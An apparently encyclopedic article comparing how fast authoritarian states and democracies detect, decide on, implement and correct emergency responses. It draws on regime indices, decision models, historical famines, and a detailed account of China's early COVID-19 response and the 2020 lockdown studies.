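# Whether authoritarian states respond to emergencies faster than democracies

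## What it means to respond faster, and why regimes might differ

COVID-19 revived the question in comparative politics of whether authoritarian states respond to emergencies faster than democracies. In 2020, commentators contrasted China's lockdowns with the American federal government's hesitation. Those who think autocracies are faster argue that a ruler who needs nobody's consent can seal off a city the same day, while skeptics argue that such a ruler may be the last to learn of the emergency.

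Governments act on their beliefs about whether authoritarian states respond to emergencies faster. A democracy that thinks it is too slow may give its executive extra powers and later fail to take them back, and a government that expects a rival to move first may rush its own decisions. The question also matters for AI, because a period of very fast progress (an AI takeoff) might leave governments only weeks or months to act.

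### Regime type and state capacity

In an authoritarian state, or autocracy, citizens cannot remove their rulers through competitive elections. The term covers one-party systems, military juntas and one-man rule. A democracy is a state where citizens can vote their rulers out in such elections and have enough freedom of speech and association for the elections to be real.

Most statistical work on the question takes its regime scores from one of two datasets. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, draws on the judgments of more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Its electoral democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and covers the quality of elections, the right to vote, and freedom of expression and association. Its liberal democracy index uses the same scale and adds civil liberties, the rule of law, and the checks that courts and the legislature place on the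 executive. Researchers also use the data to sort countries into liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies and closed autocracies. Closed autocracies hold no multiparty elections for the executive, while electoral autocracies hold them without the freedoms that would make them fair. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025 in *Democracy Report 2026*. Measurement error could have put 21 of these countries in the wrong group, so the true number of democracies could be from 74 to 95.

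| Country | Electoral index, 2025 | Liberal index, 2025 | Regime type |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 0.82 | 0.74 | Liberal democracy |
| Japan | 0.82 | 0.73 | Liberal democracy |
| Taiwan | 0.80 | 0.70 | Liberal democracy |
| United States | 0.74 | 0.57 | Electoral democracy |
| Singapore | 0.43 | 0.36 | Electoral autocracy |
| Vietnam | 0.15 | 0.10 | Closed autocracy |
| Myanmar | 0.08 | 0.01 | Closed autocracy |
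| China | 0.07 | 0.04 | Closed autocracy |

A country's scores change over time, so a study of an emergency needs the score for the year it happened. In 2025, the United States fell from 0.84 to 0.74 on the electoral index and from 0.75 to 0.57 on the liberal index, mostly because media freedom declined and Congress failed to hold the executive to account.

The older dataset, Polity, places countries on a 21-point scale from −10 to +10. Its coders subtract each country's autocracy score from its democracy score, according to the QoG Institute's *Revised Combined Polity Score*. Researchers usually classify countries at −6 or below as autocracies, those at +6 or above as democracies, and the mixed regimes in between as anocracies. According to UCF's *The Polity Project*, a university guide to the data, the scores are based on six measures covering how a country recruits its executive, what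 constrains that executive, and how open political competition is.

The two projects now disagree sharply about the United States. The Center for Systemic Peace, which runs Polity, lost its American government funding in 2020, and its public data stop at 2018. But in a notice on its website, it codes the United States at 0 from 20 January 2025, arguing that the president's authority has become unlimited. Nord and colleagues also record a steep fall in checks on the president, but they find elections largely unaffected so far and still class the country as a democracy. It is also a democracy by the definition above, which depends on whether voters can remove their rulers.

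Neither index measures state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, which depends on competent staff, money and reach. Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, divide state capacity into extractive capacity (raising taxes), coercive capacity (keeping order and defending borders) and administrative capacity (skilled officials, records, coordination). They build on the sociologist Michael Mann's distinction between infrastructural power, the ability to put decisions into effect throughout a territory, and despotic power, the range of things an elite may do without negotiating with anyone outside it. They argue that despotic power belongs with regime type and exclude it from their measure of capacity.

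To sustain a long lockdown, a government must be able to order it without seeking consent, and then feed people behind the cordon, test them and trace their contacts. The political scientist David Stasavage (2020), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and Emergency Threats*, expects autocracies with little capacity to have the worst of both worlds. Burundi's government expelled World Health Organization officials so that it could ignore COVID-19. In the Philippines, which V-Dem classes as an electoral autocracy, President Duterte could impose a severe lockdown and threaten to have violators shot, but the state could not sustain the testing and tracing that might have made it last. China's administration is unusually strong for an autocracy, so its response may not show how other autocracies would respond.

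### The four intervals

"Faster" has no clear meaning until one says where the clock starts and stops. A government's response to a threat divides into four intervals:

- The time to detect runs from the start of the threat until the people with power to act know of it.
- The time to decide runs from that knowledge until a binding decision.
- The time to implement runs from the decision until the measure works on the ground.
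- The time to correct runs from the first good evidence that a measure is wrong until the government changes or drops it.

Suppose an outbreak begins on the same day in an autocracy and a democracy. In the autocracy, local officials withhold the news, so the leadership learns of the outbreak after 20 days. It decides on a quarantine in 1 day and has it working 3 days later. In the democracy, a newspaper prints the story after 6 days, parliament debates for 9, and a less practised administration needs another 6 to start the quarantine. The autocracy decides nine times as fast, but its quarantine starts on day 24, three days after the democracy's. A foreign reporter who counts from the announcement of each quarantine will see a 3-day response in the autocracy and a 6-day response in the democracy, and will wrongly conclude that the autocracy contained the outbreak sooner.

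Under this definition of detection, a doctor or county official may know of a threat for weeks before the state counts as having detected it, because neither can order the response. People who disagree about when a state "knew" often have different officials in mind.

Correction gets the least attention. *Navigating the dual dilemma between lives, rights and livelihoods*, a comparison of COVID-19 policy in China, Singapore and South Korea, observes that most comparative research on the pandemic took a fixed set of variables from its first weeks and ignored how governments later changed course. Yet correction can matter more than everything before it. China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, very quickly collectivised all farming across a huge country, and the famine that followed killed millions. Senior party members knew enough to debate the failure at a conference at Lushan in the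 summer of 1959. But almost nobody could safely say that the policy should stop, and the party then purged Mao Zedong's main critic at the conference, Peng Dehuai.

### Vetoes, rights and the speed of decisions

The main theoretical reason to expect quick decisions from autocracies comes from the political scientist George Tsebelis. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change policy. A constitution creates some veto players, such as a president or a second chamber, while others are parties in a governing coalition. To pass an American law, the House, the Senate and the president must agree, unless two thirds of both chambers override the president. Tsebelis's book *Veto Players* shows that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and as their views move further apart.

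The seventeenth-century Dutch Republic is an example of how vetoes can delay a response. It was richer than England and could have afforded the larger navy, but single provinces and even single towns could refuse to pay for ships and crews. The Estates General approved the money for an adequate fleet in January 1654, months after the English had inflicted a defeat that such a fleet would have prevented.

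The theory has two limits. It concerns whether policy can change at all, so using it to predict what happens within days or weeks takes a further inference. How far apart the veto players' positions are also matters as much as how many players there are, and a flood or an invasion can quickly bring otherwise opposed parties to the same view. The theory also poses a problem for defenders of democracy. If vetoes slow the adoption of a good measure, they also slow the repeal of a bad one, so on this reasoning alone autocracies should be better at correcting themselves too. Something other than vetoes must explain the cases where they are worse.

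Weak legal rights save time at the next stage. Stasavage points out that when the Chinese government imposed quarantines in 2020, it did not have to prove them lawful and ran no risk of a court challenge. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* calls the combination of quick decisions and coercive power the "efficient autocracies" hypothesis.

### Bad news on its way up

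The argument on the other side is that authoritarian rulers may learn of emergencies later. An official who reports a failure in his own district risks being blamed for it, and the superior who would have to pass the report on has the same worry. In a country with a free press, the national government can learn of the problem from somebody outside this chain, but under censorship the ruler depends entirely on people with a reason to stay quiet. The late warning about Covid-19 from Wuhan is the best-known recent case. Stasavage argues that nobody could have suppressed the news if the outbreak had started in a large American city.

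In addition to this flow of information, elections should put pressure on governments to act, since voters can remove those that fail them. *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* makes this argument and cites an analysis by *The Economist* of epidemics from 1960 to February 2020, in which democracies had lower death rates on average. This evidence is indirect, because death rates depend on hospitals and incomes as well as on early warning.

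Rulers may respond slowly because they do not know about an emergency or because they know and do nothing. Censorship keeps them ignorant, which lengthens the time to detect an emergency. Not facing elections allows them to neglect emergencies they know about, which lengthens the time to decide, possibly without limit. Better sensors and surveillance can help a dictator who wants to know, but neglect requires a different remedy.

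### A thousand years of famines and epidemics

Stasavage argues that it is a mistake to ask which regime does better, because each has a characteristic strength and weakness. Autocracies with high state capacity can act decisively, but they can also hide or ignore a problem, while democracies find it hard both to hide a problem and to act on it. He traces this pattern back a thousand years, mostly through famines, since no medieval government understood how diseases spread. The limited evidence on epidemics fits the pattern. China's central state had banned travel to contain disease by 1187, according to Chinese documents, while England's quarantine rules began under Henry VIII and were largely local.

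In 1012 drought destroyed the rice crop in the Yangtze Valley. Emperor Zhenzong of the Song dynasty had learned of an early-ripening, drought-resistant variety from Champa, in what is now central Vietnam. Farmers in Fujian province had grown it for decades. He obtained thirty thousand bushels of seed and sent it to the stricken areas with officials to teach farmers how to grow it, which greatly relieved the famine. When drought and locusts struck the provinces of Huainan and Henan in 862, Emperor Yizong of the Tang dynasty kept requisitioning food from both to supply his armies in the south.

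In 1315, cold and rain ruined harvests in England and across Western Europe. Edward II ruled with an active parliament, and he could not ignore the crisis. He tried to cap prices and limit grain exports. But he had only a few dozen officials under his direct command, barons and localities set their own policies, and grain merchants seem to have done largely as they pleased.

The evidence that autocracies can use their power well or badly is stronger than the evidence that democracies must be slow to act. Zhenzong and Yizong both headed a centralised autocracy that could move food between provinces, but Zhenzong used that power for relief and Yizong used it to take more. The contrast between Zhenzong and Edward is weaker evidence. Edward had to share power and also lacked a bureaucracy, so his failure could reflect low state capacity as easily as shared power. The two went together in medieval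 Europe, because kings without officials had to govern through assemblies, but they do not in modern Japan or Germany. Stasavage himself counts Taiwan, South Korea and Germany among the quick responders of 2020.

### What elections reward, and what legislatures can delegate

Voters punish and reward governments over disasters, but not in a way that would make leaders act early. Research reviewed by Stasavage finds that American voters reward incumbents for spending on relief, and that German voters' gratitude for flood relief can last for years. There is no comparable evidence that voters reward spending on prevention. This is probably because voters can see relief payments but not the floods that prevention averts.

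Presidents have had the same experience with epidemics. Woodrow Wilson did little about the influenza of 1918 and was little criticized for it. In 1976 Gerald Ford set out to vaccinate the whole American population against a flu strain that some experts linked to the one from 1918. The strain turned out to be mild, and both left and right ridiculed him. Elections thus seem to put the most pressure on leaders once everyone can see the danger, which may be late, and may even discourage them from acting on an uncertain warning. Researchers could use the lockdowns of 2020 to test how strongly electoral pressure moved governments.

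Democracies can temporarily suspend some of their own vetoes in an emergency. In the Roman Republic, the senate and consuls could give one man exceptional authority over a particular emergency for a limited period. According to the account Stasavage follows, these dictators dealt with the emergency and resigned, and the practice worked for about three centuries. Modern versions usually let a sitting leader rule by decree, and their record is worse. Article 48 of Germany's Weimar constitution gave the president that right. Presidents without a majority came to use it routinely for economic policy, and after the Reichstag fire in February 1933 it gave Hitler the legal means to become a dictator. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán obtained wide powers of decree during COVID-19. In reaction to Weimar, Germany's 1949 constitution restricts central power so tightly that in 2020 it was hard to settle which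 level of government could declare an emergency.

Taiwan and South Korea took a different approach. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, Taiwan's government set up a command centre that could combine data from different agencies. In 2020 it linked health insurance records with customs, immigration and mobile phone data to find people at risk. South Korea handled an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, badly in 2015. Its legislature then allowed the health ministry to collect telecommunications data for tracing, required hospitals to report suspected infections and gave citizens a right to free tests. Both governments had debated these powers years in advance, when delay did little harm, and kept them narrow, so they had little left to decide when COVID-19 arrived. The weakness of this approach is that it took an earlier outbreak to persuade both countries to adopt it.

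### Two officials and one alarm

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz presented a model that makes the trade-off between missing threats and raising false alarms precise. In the model, people who judge projects sometimes reject good ones and sometimes accept bad ones, and how often their organisation errs depends on how it combines their judgments. In a hierarchy, two managers must approve a project in turn, while in a polyarchy either manager can approve it alone.

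Suppose two officials are assessing threats instead of projects, and each examines the same signs independently. Each recognises a real threat with probability 0.7 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.1. If either can sound the alarm alone, a real threat is missed only when both fail to recognise it, so the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. If both must agree, that chance falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Requiring agreement also reduces the chance of a false alarm, from 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19 to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

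| Arrangement | Real threats caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One official alone | 70% | 10% |
| Either can sound the alarm | 91% | 19% |
| Both must agree | 49% | 1% |

Which arrangement is better depends on how common real threats are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Letting either official sound the alarm catches 42 more of every hundred real threats but adds 18 false alarms for every hundred harmless signs. If only one sign in a hundred is a real threat, the open arrangement is better when a missed threat does more than about 42 times as much harm as a false alarm. A missed pandemic easily meets that condition, but a missed minor nuisance does not.

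A government may be a hierarchy or a polyarchy when it passes on warnings, and need not have the same structure when it approves action. A censored bureaucracy passes on warnings as a hierarchy does, because every level can stop them. With three levels, the share of real threats that reach the top falls to 34%. Doctors, journalists and local politicians who can all speak in public form a polyarchy. The positions reverse when a government approves action, since a democracy whose two legislative chambers must both consent is a hierarchy, while a dictator is a single official who decides alone.

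Multiplying the probabilities for each stage gives the share of real threats a state acts on at the first attempt. For a democracy with open warnings and two veto players, this is 0.91 × 0.49, or about 45%. For an autocracy with two levels of reporting and one decider, it is 0.49 × 0.7, or about 34%. With a third veto player, the democracy's figure drops to 31%, below the autocracy's. These probabilities are invented for illustration, and the calculation assumes that officials err independently, which people who fear the same superior do not. The example does show that the number of vetoes and the openness of warnings can each decide which regime acts on more threats.

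The model measures errors rather than time, but missing a real threat delays the response when officials can review the evidence again. If the two officials do this afresh every week, a real threat triggers the alarm after 1.1 reviews on average when either can raise it, and after about two when both must agree. Sah (1991) includes time directly in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, arguing that more deliberation may make a decision more accurate but waiting makes it less valuable, and that coordination between decision makers nearly always adds to the wait.

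Sah also argues that centralised states should produce both the best performances and the worst, and his examples are Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore and Idi Amin's Uganda. He reasons by analogy with a country's wealth being invested by managers of unequal skill. A single manager would earn the same return on average as many managers, but the results would vary much more, because good and bad luck in choosing managers largely cancel out when there are many. He complains that admirers of centralised development cited South Korea and Singapore and left out the many dictatorships that did badly. Judging emergency response by its most impressive cases can mislead in the same way.

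### The arithmetic of delay

How much a faster response matters depends on how fast the problem grows. If it doubles every *d* days, a delay of *t* days multiplies it by 2^(*t*/*d*). Early in an epidemic with a doubling time of three days, one week of delay multiplies the number of infections by about 5, and twenty days multiply it by about 100. With a doubling time of thirty days, the same delays multiply the problem by only 1.2 and 1.6. The formula holds only while growth is exponential. In an epidemic, exponential growth ends when people change their behaviour or too few people are left to infect.

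A day's delay has the same effect in the formula whichever interval it comes from. A government that loses twenty days in detection and then saves a week in deciding is still thirteen days behind, and at a three-day doubling time it faces a problem about twenty times as large. At the same rate, spending three days confirming a warning doubles the problem the government will face if the warning is true. That favours cheap measures that a government can take before it is sure and drop if the warning was wrong.

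The COVID-19 pandemic shows how much can be at stake in an emergency response and how hard that is to judge from death counts. *Global ecological analysis of COVID-19 mortality* reports a median of 684 documented COVID-19 deaths per million people in Western countries in 2020, against 6 per million in the East, and attributes the West's loss of control to early delays in national responses. This comparison is by region rather than regime type, but in the same data, deaths also rose with a country's democracy score. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* finds fewer deaths in more democratic countries and attributes the disagreement to how deaths are counted. It uses excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above what would be expected in normal times, which a government cannot lower by leaving COVID-19 off death certificates.

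## The first weeks of COVID-19 in Wuhan

China's response to COVID-19 supports both sides of the argument about whether authoritarian states respond faster to emergencies. News that the virus spread between people took more than three weeks to get from a hospital ward to the public. But the order closing Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, took effect eight hours after the authorities issued it.

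### From the first patients to the lockdown

Nobody knows exactly when the outbreak began. Chinese authorities say the first known patient developed symptoms on 8 December 2019, but doctors writing in *The Lancet* dated the first symptoms to 1 December, and a Hong Kong newspaper dated them to 17 November. The US Congressional Research Service's day-by-day chronology, *COVID-19 and China* (2020), records all three dates.

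In late December, Wuhan's hospitals sent samples from patients with an unexplained pneumonia to commercial laboratories. On 27 December, one of these laboratories told Wuhan Central Hospital by phone that it had found a new coronavirus. The same day, at another hospital, the respiratory specialist Zhang Jixian reported that three members of one family had the same illness. She reasoned that they were unlikely to have fallen ill together unless the disease was infectious. Her hospital told the district's disease control centre.

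On the afternoon of 30 December, Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals an internal notice ordering them to count cases of pneumonia of unknown cause. Someone leaked it online within 12 minutes. Ai Fen, the head of emergency medicine at Wuhan Central Hospital, sent colleagues a laboratory report that wrongly identified the disease as SARS, and the ophthalmologist Li Wenliang passed it on to former classmates in a private chat. The next day the city alerted the National Health Commission in Beijing and announced 27 cases. The World Health Organization's headquarters learned of the outbreak from a machine-translated Chinese press report, although international rules require governments to notify the organization.

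Wuhan closed the seafood market linked to many of the patients on 1 January, and its police announced that they had dealt with eight people for "spreading rumors". On 3 January the police made Li sign a letter of reprimand for his message. He later caught the virus and died on 7 February, aged 33.

Meanwhile, the Wuhan Institute of Virology had decoded the virus's genome by 2 January, but the National Health Commission forbade laboratories to publish anything about the disease without permission. *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), an Associated Press investigation in the Los Angeles Times, found that two more government laboratories and a Shanghai team led by Zhang Yongzhen had the sequence by 5 January. Zhang's team published it on 11 January without waiting for the authorities, and the government laboratories then hurried to release theirs.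 On 12 January, Shanghai's health commission closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" without giving a reason.

On 13 January, Thailand confirmed the first case outside China. On 14 January, Ma Xiaowei, the head of the National Health Commission, held a confidential teleconference with provincial officials. According to a memo obtained by the Associated Press and described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China didn’t warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days* (2020), he called the outbreak the most severe challenge since SARS. The memo said human-to-human transmission was possible and every locality had to prepare for a pandemic. But on 15 January, a senior disease control official told state television that the risk of sustained transmission between people was low. Three days later, more than 40,000 Wuhan households held a communal New Year banquet.

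The government's public position changed on 20 January, when Zhong Nanshan, a doctor famous for his work on SARS, confirmed that the virus was spreading between people, and Xi Jinping made his first public comments on it. At 2 a.m. on 23 January, Wuhan's new epidemic command centre ordered the city to suspend public transport and barred residents from leaving, starting at 10 a.m.

### Measuring the delay

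If the outbreak began on 8 December, 46 days passed before the lockdown order. How much of that time was spent detecting the outbreak, and how much deciding what to do, depends on who had to know about it before China can be said to have known.

| When the authorities "knew" | Time to detect | Time to decide | Time to implement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December: Wuhan alerts the National Health Commission | 23 days | 23 days | 8 hours |
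| 14 January: the teleconference conveys Xi's instructions | 37 days | 9 days | 8 hours |
| 20 January: Zhong's expert group briefs the cabinet | 43 days | 3 days | 8 hours |

The middle row best fits the definition of detection. On 31 December Beijing knew of a cluster of pneumonia cases, while the memo of 14 January shows that officials who could order a national response knew they might be facing a pandemic. Xi later said he had demanded measures against the disease at a meeting of the party's top leaders on 7 January. If he had, the decision took 16 days, but state media reports of that meeting did not mention the outbreak. China's reputation for deciding within days depends on counting from mid-January or later.

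The eight hours cover only the transport ban, and an estimated five million people had left Wuhan before it began. Other parts of the response took longer. Wuhan built Huoshenshan, an emergency hospital with about 1,000 beds, in roughly ten days, modeled on one Beijing built during SARS. It also used stadiums to isolate patients. By 25 January, 30 of mainland China's 31 provinces and equivalent regions had declared their highest level of health emergency, and by late February an estimated 760 million people were under some form of lockdown, according to Good Authority, a political science website. Few states could have moved so many people and supplies that quickly.

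The authorities were slower to correct themselves. On 5 January, Wuhan's health commission announced that it had found no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission, although Zhang Jixian had reported the infected family nine days earlier. The authorities took 15 days to withdraw that reassurance. The delay was eight days if counted more leniently from 12 January, when a team led by the microbiologist Yuen Kwok-yung confirmed the virus in six members of a family in Shenzhen.

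### Why the warning stalled

After SARS, China tried to prevent such delays by setting up an online network through which hospitals could report infectious diseases directly to the national disease control centre. The political scientist Dali Yang (2026) describes it as an attempt to bypass layers of bureaucracy by empowering ordinary clinicians. In 2013 the head of the national health authority told legislators that the network had cut the average reporting time from five days to four hours and covered 98% of medical institutions at county level and above, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Delayed Response in Wuhan Reveals Legal Holes* (2020). More than 8,200 officials took part in one online drill, the NZ Herald reported.

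The network let any hospital raise the alarm alone, so in Sah and Stiglitz's terms it should have turned a hierarchy into a polyarchy, but Wuhan's officials restored the hierarchy. Hospitals deferred to local health officials, who withheld cases from the network, according to a New York Times report reposted by Energy Bulletin. Medical staff had to report to their supervisors before sending information higher. To confirm a case, doctors needed both a positive test and a sample sequenced in Beijing. According to the same New York Times reporting, quoted in the blog post *Fail-Safe System ... Failed* (2020), the central health authorities first learned of the outbreak from the leaked notices.

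Local officials had a strong reason to avoid bad news in January, when the city and provincial legislatures met. Wuhan's legislature held its annual session from 6 to 10 January, and the city's health commission issued no updates during it. Between the two sessions, the commission lowered its case total from 59 to 41. The provincial legislature met in Wuhan from 12 to 17 January, and the commission published daily updates with no new infections. It reported new cases again on 17 January, after the session had closed. The timing is circumstantial evidence that officials withheld bad news, but the behaviour of the virus cannot explain it.

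Doctors were also afraid. National news outlets reported that the eight people accused of spreading rumours had been punished, and Yang told the Associated Press that this intimidated the whole profession. At Wuhan Central Hospital, a senior official told Ai Fen not to discuss the pneumonia cases with anyone, even her husband.

The law gave officials another reason to stay silent. Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, said he could disclose information only after receiving authorisation. The Regulatory Review explains that China's rules rely heavily on national health authorities and experts to judge and announce outbreaks. Local officials therefore had to wait for permission from people who were further from the patients and knew less. The national disease control centre raised its own emergency level in early January but had no authority to alert the public.

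Zhou's defence explains only part of what happened. The restriction on public announcements did not prevent hospitals from reporting cases to Beijing or require the city to let the banquet go ahead. In *Centralization vs. Decentralization in COVID-19 Responses*, Lv, Luo and Duckett trace the problem to how China divided authority after SARS, when it tried to centralise early disease reporting while decentralising the response. Local leaders could still influence the reports that the central government relied on.

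### What Wuhan hid and what Beijing withheld

In February 2020 the Chinese Communist Party dismissed the party secretaries of Wuhan and Hubei, the surrounding province, along with the two heads of Hubei's health commission. Much of the evidence implicates local officials, who kept cases out of the national disease-reporting network, punished people who spoke about the outbreak, and told residents that it was not growing. Hubei's health commission reportedly ordered genomics companies to stop testing samples from Wuhan and destroy those they had.

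But the order against publishing research came from Beijing, as did the secrecy after 14 January. The National Health Commission said the order was meant to prevent an accidental release of the virus and ensure consistent results. The risk of a release could justify restrictions on handling samples, but not on publishing a genome sequence, which cannot infect anyone. The commission also sent provinces 63 pages of instructions telling hospitals to open fever clinics and protect their staff, and marked them as not for public disclosure. More than 3,000 people caught the virus in the six days between the teleconference and the public warning, according to the Associated Press's documents and expert estimates.

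The national disease control centre registered no new cases from 5 January until 17 January, although hundreds of patients were going to hospitals across the country. The Associated Press could not establish whether local officials had failed to report the cases or national officials had failed to record them. Yuen said he told disease control offices at every level, including Beijing, about the Shenzhen family, yet the national figures did not include their cases. At least some of the failure seems to have occurred at the national level.

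Beijing's experts also made mistakes that could have happened without a cover-up. Two teams visited Wuhan in early January and found no clear sign of transmission between people. They looked for severe pneumonia in patients who had been to the market, so they missed mild cases and people infected elsewhere. The leader of the second team later wrote that he had always suspected human-to-human transmission, so it is hard to tell how much the experts missed and how much they suspected but felt unable to say.

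### The precedent of SARS

SARS followed a similar course. China first reported the outbreak to the World Health Organization on 11 February 2003, 87 days after the first known patient fell ill on 16 November 2002. Officials kept concealing cases in Beijing until April, when the military surgeon Jiang Yanyong told the press that hospitals there had far more patients than the government admitted. The party then dismissed the health minister and Beijing's mayor and began a vigorous national campaign against the disease.

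By 4 January 2020 the government had confirmed the new outbreak to the World Health Organization, 27 days after the official date of the first symptoms and about three times faster than in the earlier outbreak. In both outbreaks, officials withheld information, people outside the official channels exposed it, and the leadership acted forcefully once it had publicly committed itself. Two cases from one country are not enough to separate the effects of autocracy from those of China's own institutions. Soviet officials' early silence about Chernobyl in 1986 suggests that the problem extends beyond China.

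### How many cases earlier action could have prevented

Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated the effect of the delay in a 2020 study in *Nature*. Their model divides the population into people who can catch the virus, those infected but not yet infectious, those who are infectious, and those who no longer spread it. They used mobile phone data from 340 Chinese cities to estimate how many people travelled between cities and how far everyday contact fell. They used the time between first symptoms and a confirmed diagnosis to set how long patients went on infecting others. They then reran the simulation with the same measures starting earlier or later.

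The University of Southampton's *Early and combined interventions crucial in tackling Covid-19 spread in China* (2020) gives a model estimate of 114,325 cases in China by the end of February.

| Start of the measures | Change in cases | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks earlier | 95% fewer | 5,700 |
| Two weeks earlier | 86% fewer | 16,000 |
| One week earlier | 66% fewer | 39,000 |
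| As it happened | – | 114,000 |
| One week later | 3 times as many | 343,000 |
| Three weeks later | 18 times as many | 2.1 million |

These figures imply that cases doubled about every five days. One week before the lockdown was 16 January, two days after the secret teleconference. By the model's estimate, China would have prevented about two thirds of the cases if it had acted openly and fully then, almost as soon as its leadership had recognised the danger.

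The estimate for three weeks is less realistic. It moves the entire response to 2 January, but Chinese laboratories did not have test kits until about 10 January, according to the government's timeline. The model also assumes that patients infect nobody once doctors have identified them. *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, Johns Hopkins' review of the study, says this may exaggerate the value of finding cases. It adds that the estimated total implies that China detected more than half of all infections, so the real epidemic may have been much larger.

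The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to preprint on the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions* that imposing restrictions earlier is better only if the government's sole aim is to make the first wave as small as possible. A fuller calculation would include the social and economic costs of the restrictions and what happens after they end.

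In the model, finding and isolating patients early prevented more cases than any other measure, but officials had spent weeks obstructing efforts to identify patients. Bans on travel between cities, the most dramatic part of the lockdown, prevented the fewest cases because the virus had already left Hubei when they began.

### Taiwan's response to the same warning

Taiwan, a democracy with close travel links to the mainland, began health checks on board flights from Wuhan on 31 December. From 5 January it tested for 26 viruses in people who had been in Wuhan in the previous 14 days and had a fever or respiratory symptoms, according to *Tourism under the Early Phase of COVID-19 in Four APEC Economies*. It made the new disease notifiable on 15 January and opened its epidemic command centre on 20 January, the same day Wuhan established its own. Taiwan banned foreign travellers arriving from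 mainland China on 7 February, according to *A pre-symptomatic incubation model for precision strategies of screening, quarantine, and isolation*.

Taiwan was therefore no faster than China at taking drastic measures. Its advantage came from taking milder measures three weeks earlier, when the warning could still have been a false alarm. *Suppression of the alpha, delta, and omicron variants of SARS-Cov-2 in Taiwan* reports that Taiwan closed its border one day after China's first reported case, compared with an average of 50 days in 49 other countries and territories. The one-day figure exaggerates the difference, because the paper appears to count the flight checks as a border closure.

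The two governments also interpreted similar evidence differently. Taiwanese experts visited Wuhan on 13 and 14 January, and a Chinese health official told them that limited human-to-human transmission "cannot be excluded". One of the visitors concluded that it was certainly happening. Wuhan's health commission published almost the same statement on 15 January, but added that the risk of sustained transmission was low.

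*How Taiwan prevented the outbreak of COVID-19* (Hwang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports that Taiwan had recorded 440 cases, most of them imported, and seven deaths by 6 June 2020. Speed was only one reason the numbers were so low. Taiwan is an island and had prepared for another outbreak since SARS. Its officials also learned about the cases in Wuhan from news reports, which probably drew on the notices leaked there, so they did not have to discover the disease themselves. Taiwan's record is therefore evidence of how quickly a democracy can act on a warning, but not of how quickly it would detect a new virus at home.

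### Would any country have lost time?

Any country where the virus first appeared would have lost some time. Pneumonia is common in December, so a doctor who sees one case has little reason to suspect a new disease. The company that first sequenced the virus did not realise that many people were ill with it. Even after the first reports, officials had to consider the harm a false alarm could do. Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist at the University of Hong Kong, told the Associated Press that a premature warning can damage health officials' credibility and make it harder to mobilise the public later. Ray Yip, who formerly headed the American disease control agency's office in China, thought it was reasonable to wait until 20 January to warn the public because the government was already acting in private.

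This argument works well for the 19 days before 27 December, when neither a laboratory nor a doctor had raised the alarm. It also excuses some of the time that followed, since experts needed to check the first reports, but it does not justify punishing doctors or withholding the virus's genetic sequence, which other countries needed for their tests. Thai scientists who found the virus in a traveller from Wuhan had no Chinese sequence to compare with theirs. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *Second report on progress* (2021) concluded that local and national authorities in China could have applied health measures more forcefully in January 2020, according to ABC17 News' *China and WHO acted too slowly to contain Covid-19, says independent panel*.

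A democracy would probably have found it harder to suppress the early reports, but it might not have acted on them. Kleinfeld (2020), in *Do Authoritarian or Democratic Countries Handle Pandemics Better?*, argues that experience of SARS, public trust and state capacity mattered more than regime type, and notes that the American government played down the danger and tested too few people. According to The Journal (2021), the panel also held that every country where transmission was likely should have begun containment immediately. After 20 January, the virus was known to be contagious, but many other governments still waited for weeks to act.

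## Which governments locked down first in 2020

Once China confirmed on 20 January 2020 that the new coronavirus was contagious, governments everywhere had the same warning. By early April, nearly every country had closed its schools. The lockdowns of that spring are therefore the largest available test of whether authoritarian states act sooner in an emergency.

The lockdown dates of 2020 mainly measure how long governments took to decide. The warning was public, so governments did not have to rely on local officials to report the outbreak honestly, as Beijing had in December 2019. But governments still had to find cases inside their own borders, and how well they did so has a surprisingly large effect on the results.

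Some researchers find that democracies acted more slowly than authoritarian states, some that they acted faster, and some that regime type made no difference. Many of them used the same policy data, so much of the disagreement comes from which countries they included, which measures they counted and the date from which they measured the delay.

### How researchers measured speed

Most of the studies use the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, which scores each government's measures every day. It records, for example, whether a school closure was advisory or compulsory and whether it covered the whole country. It also combines the scores into a stringency index from 0 to 100.

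The most common method is event history analysis, which estimates how the chance of an event changes over time and with a country's traits. Its results are usually hazard ratios. Suppose 10% of the countries with open schools close them on a given day. Countries with a trait whose hazard ratio is 1.35 would close theirs at a rate of 13.5% a day, and a ratio of 0.8 would make the rate 8%.

Event history analysis can include governments that never acted, which have no number of days to count. It can also account for case numbers that change daily, which is hard to do with the simpler method of comparing the average number of days governments took to act.

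### Evidence that democracies were slower

*Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) examines when 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, first applied each of five measures nationwide: closing schools, closing workplaces, cancelling public events, restricting movement and running information campaigns. It follows each country from its first reported case until 30 March 2020. Each extra point on V-Dem's electoral democracy index, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, lowered the daily chance of adopting a measure by about 6%.

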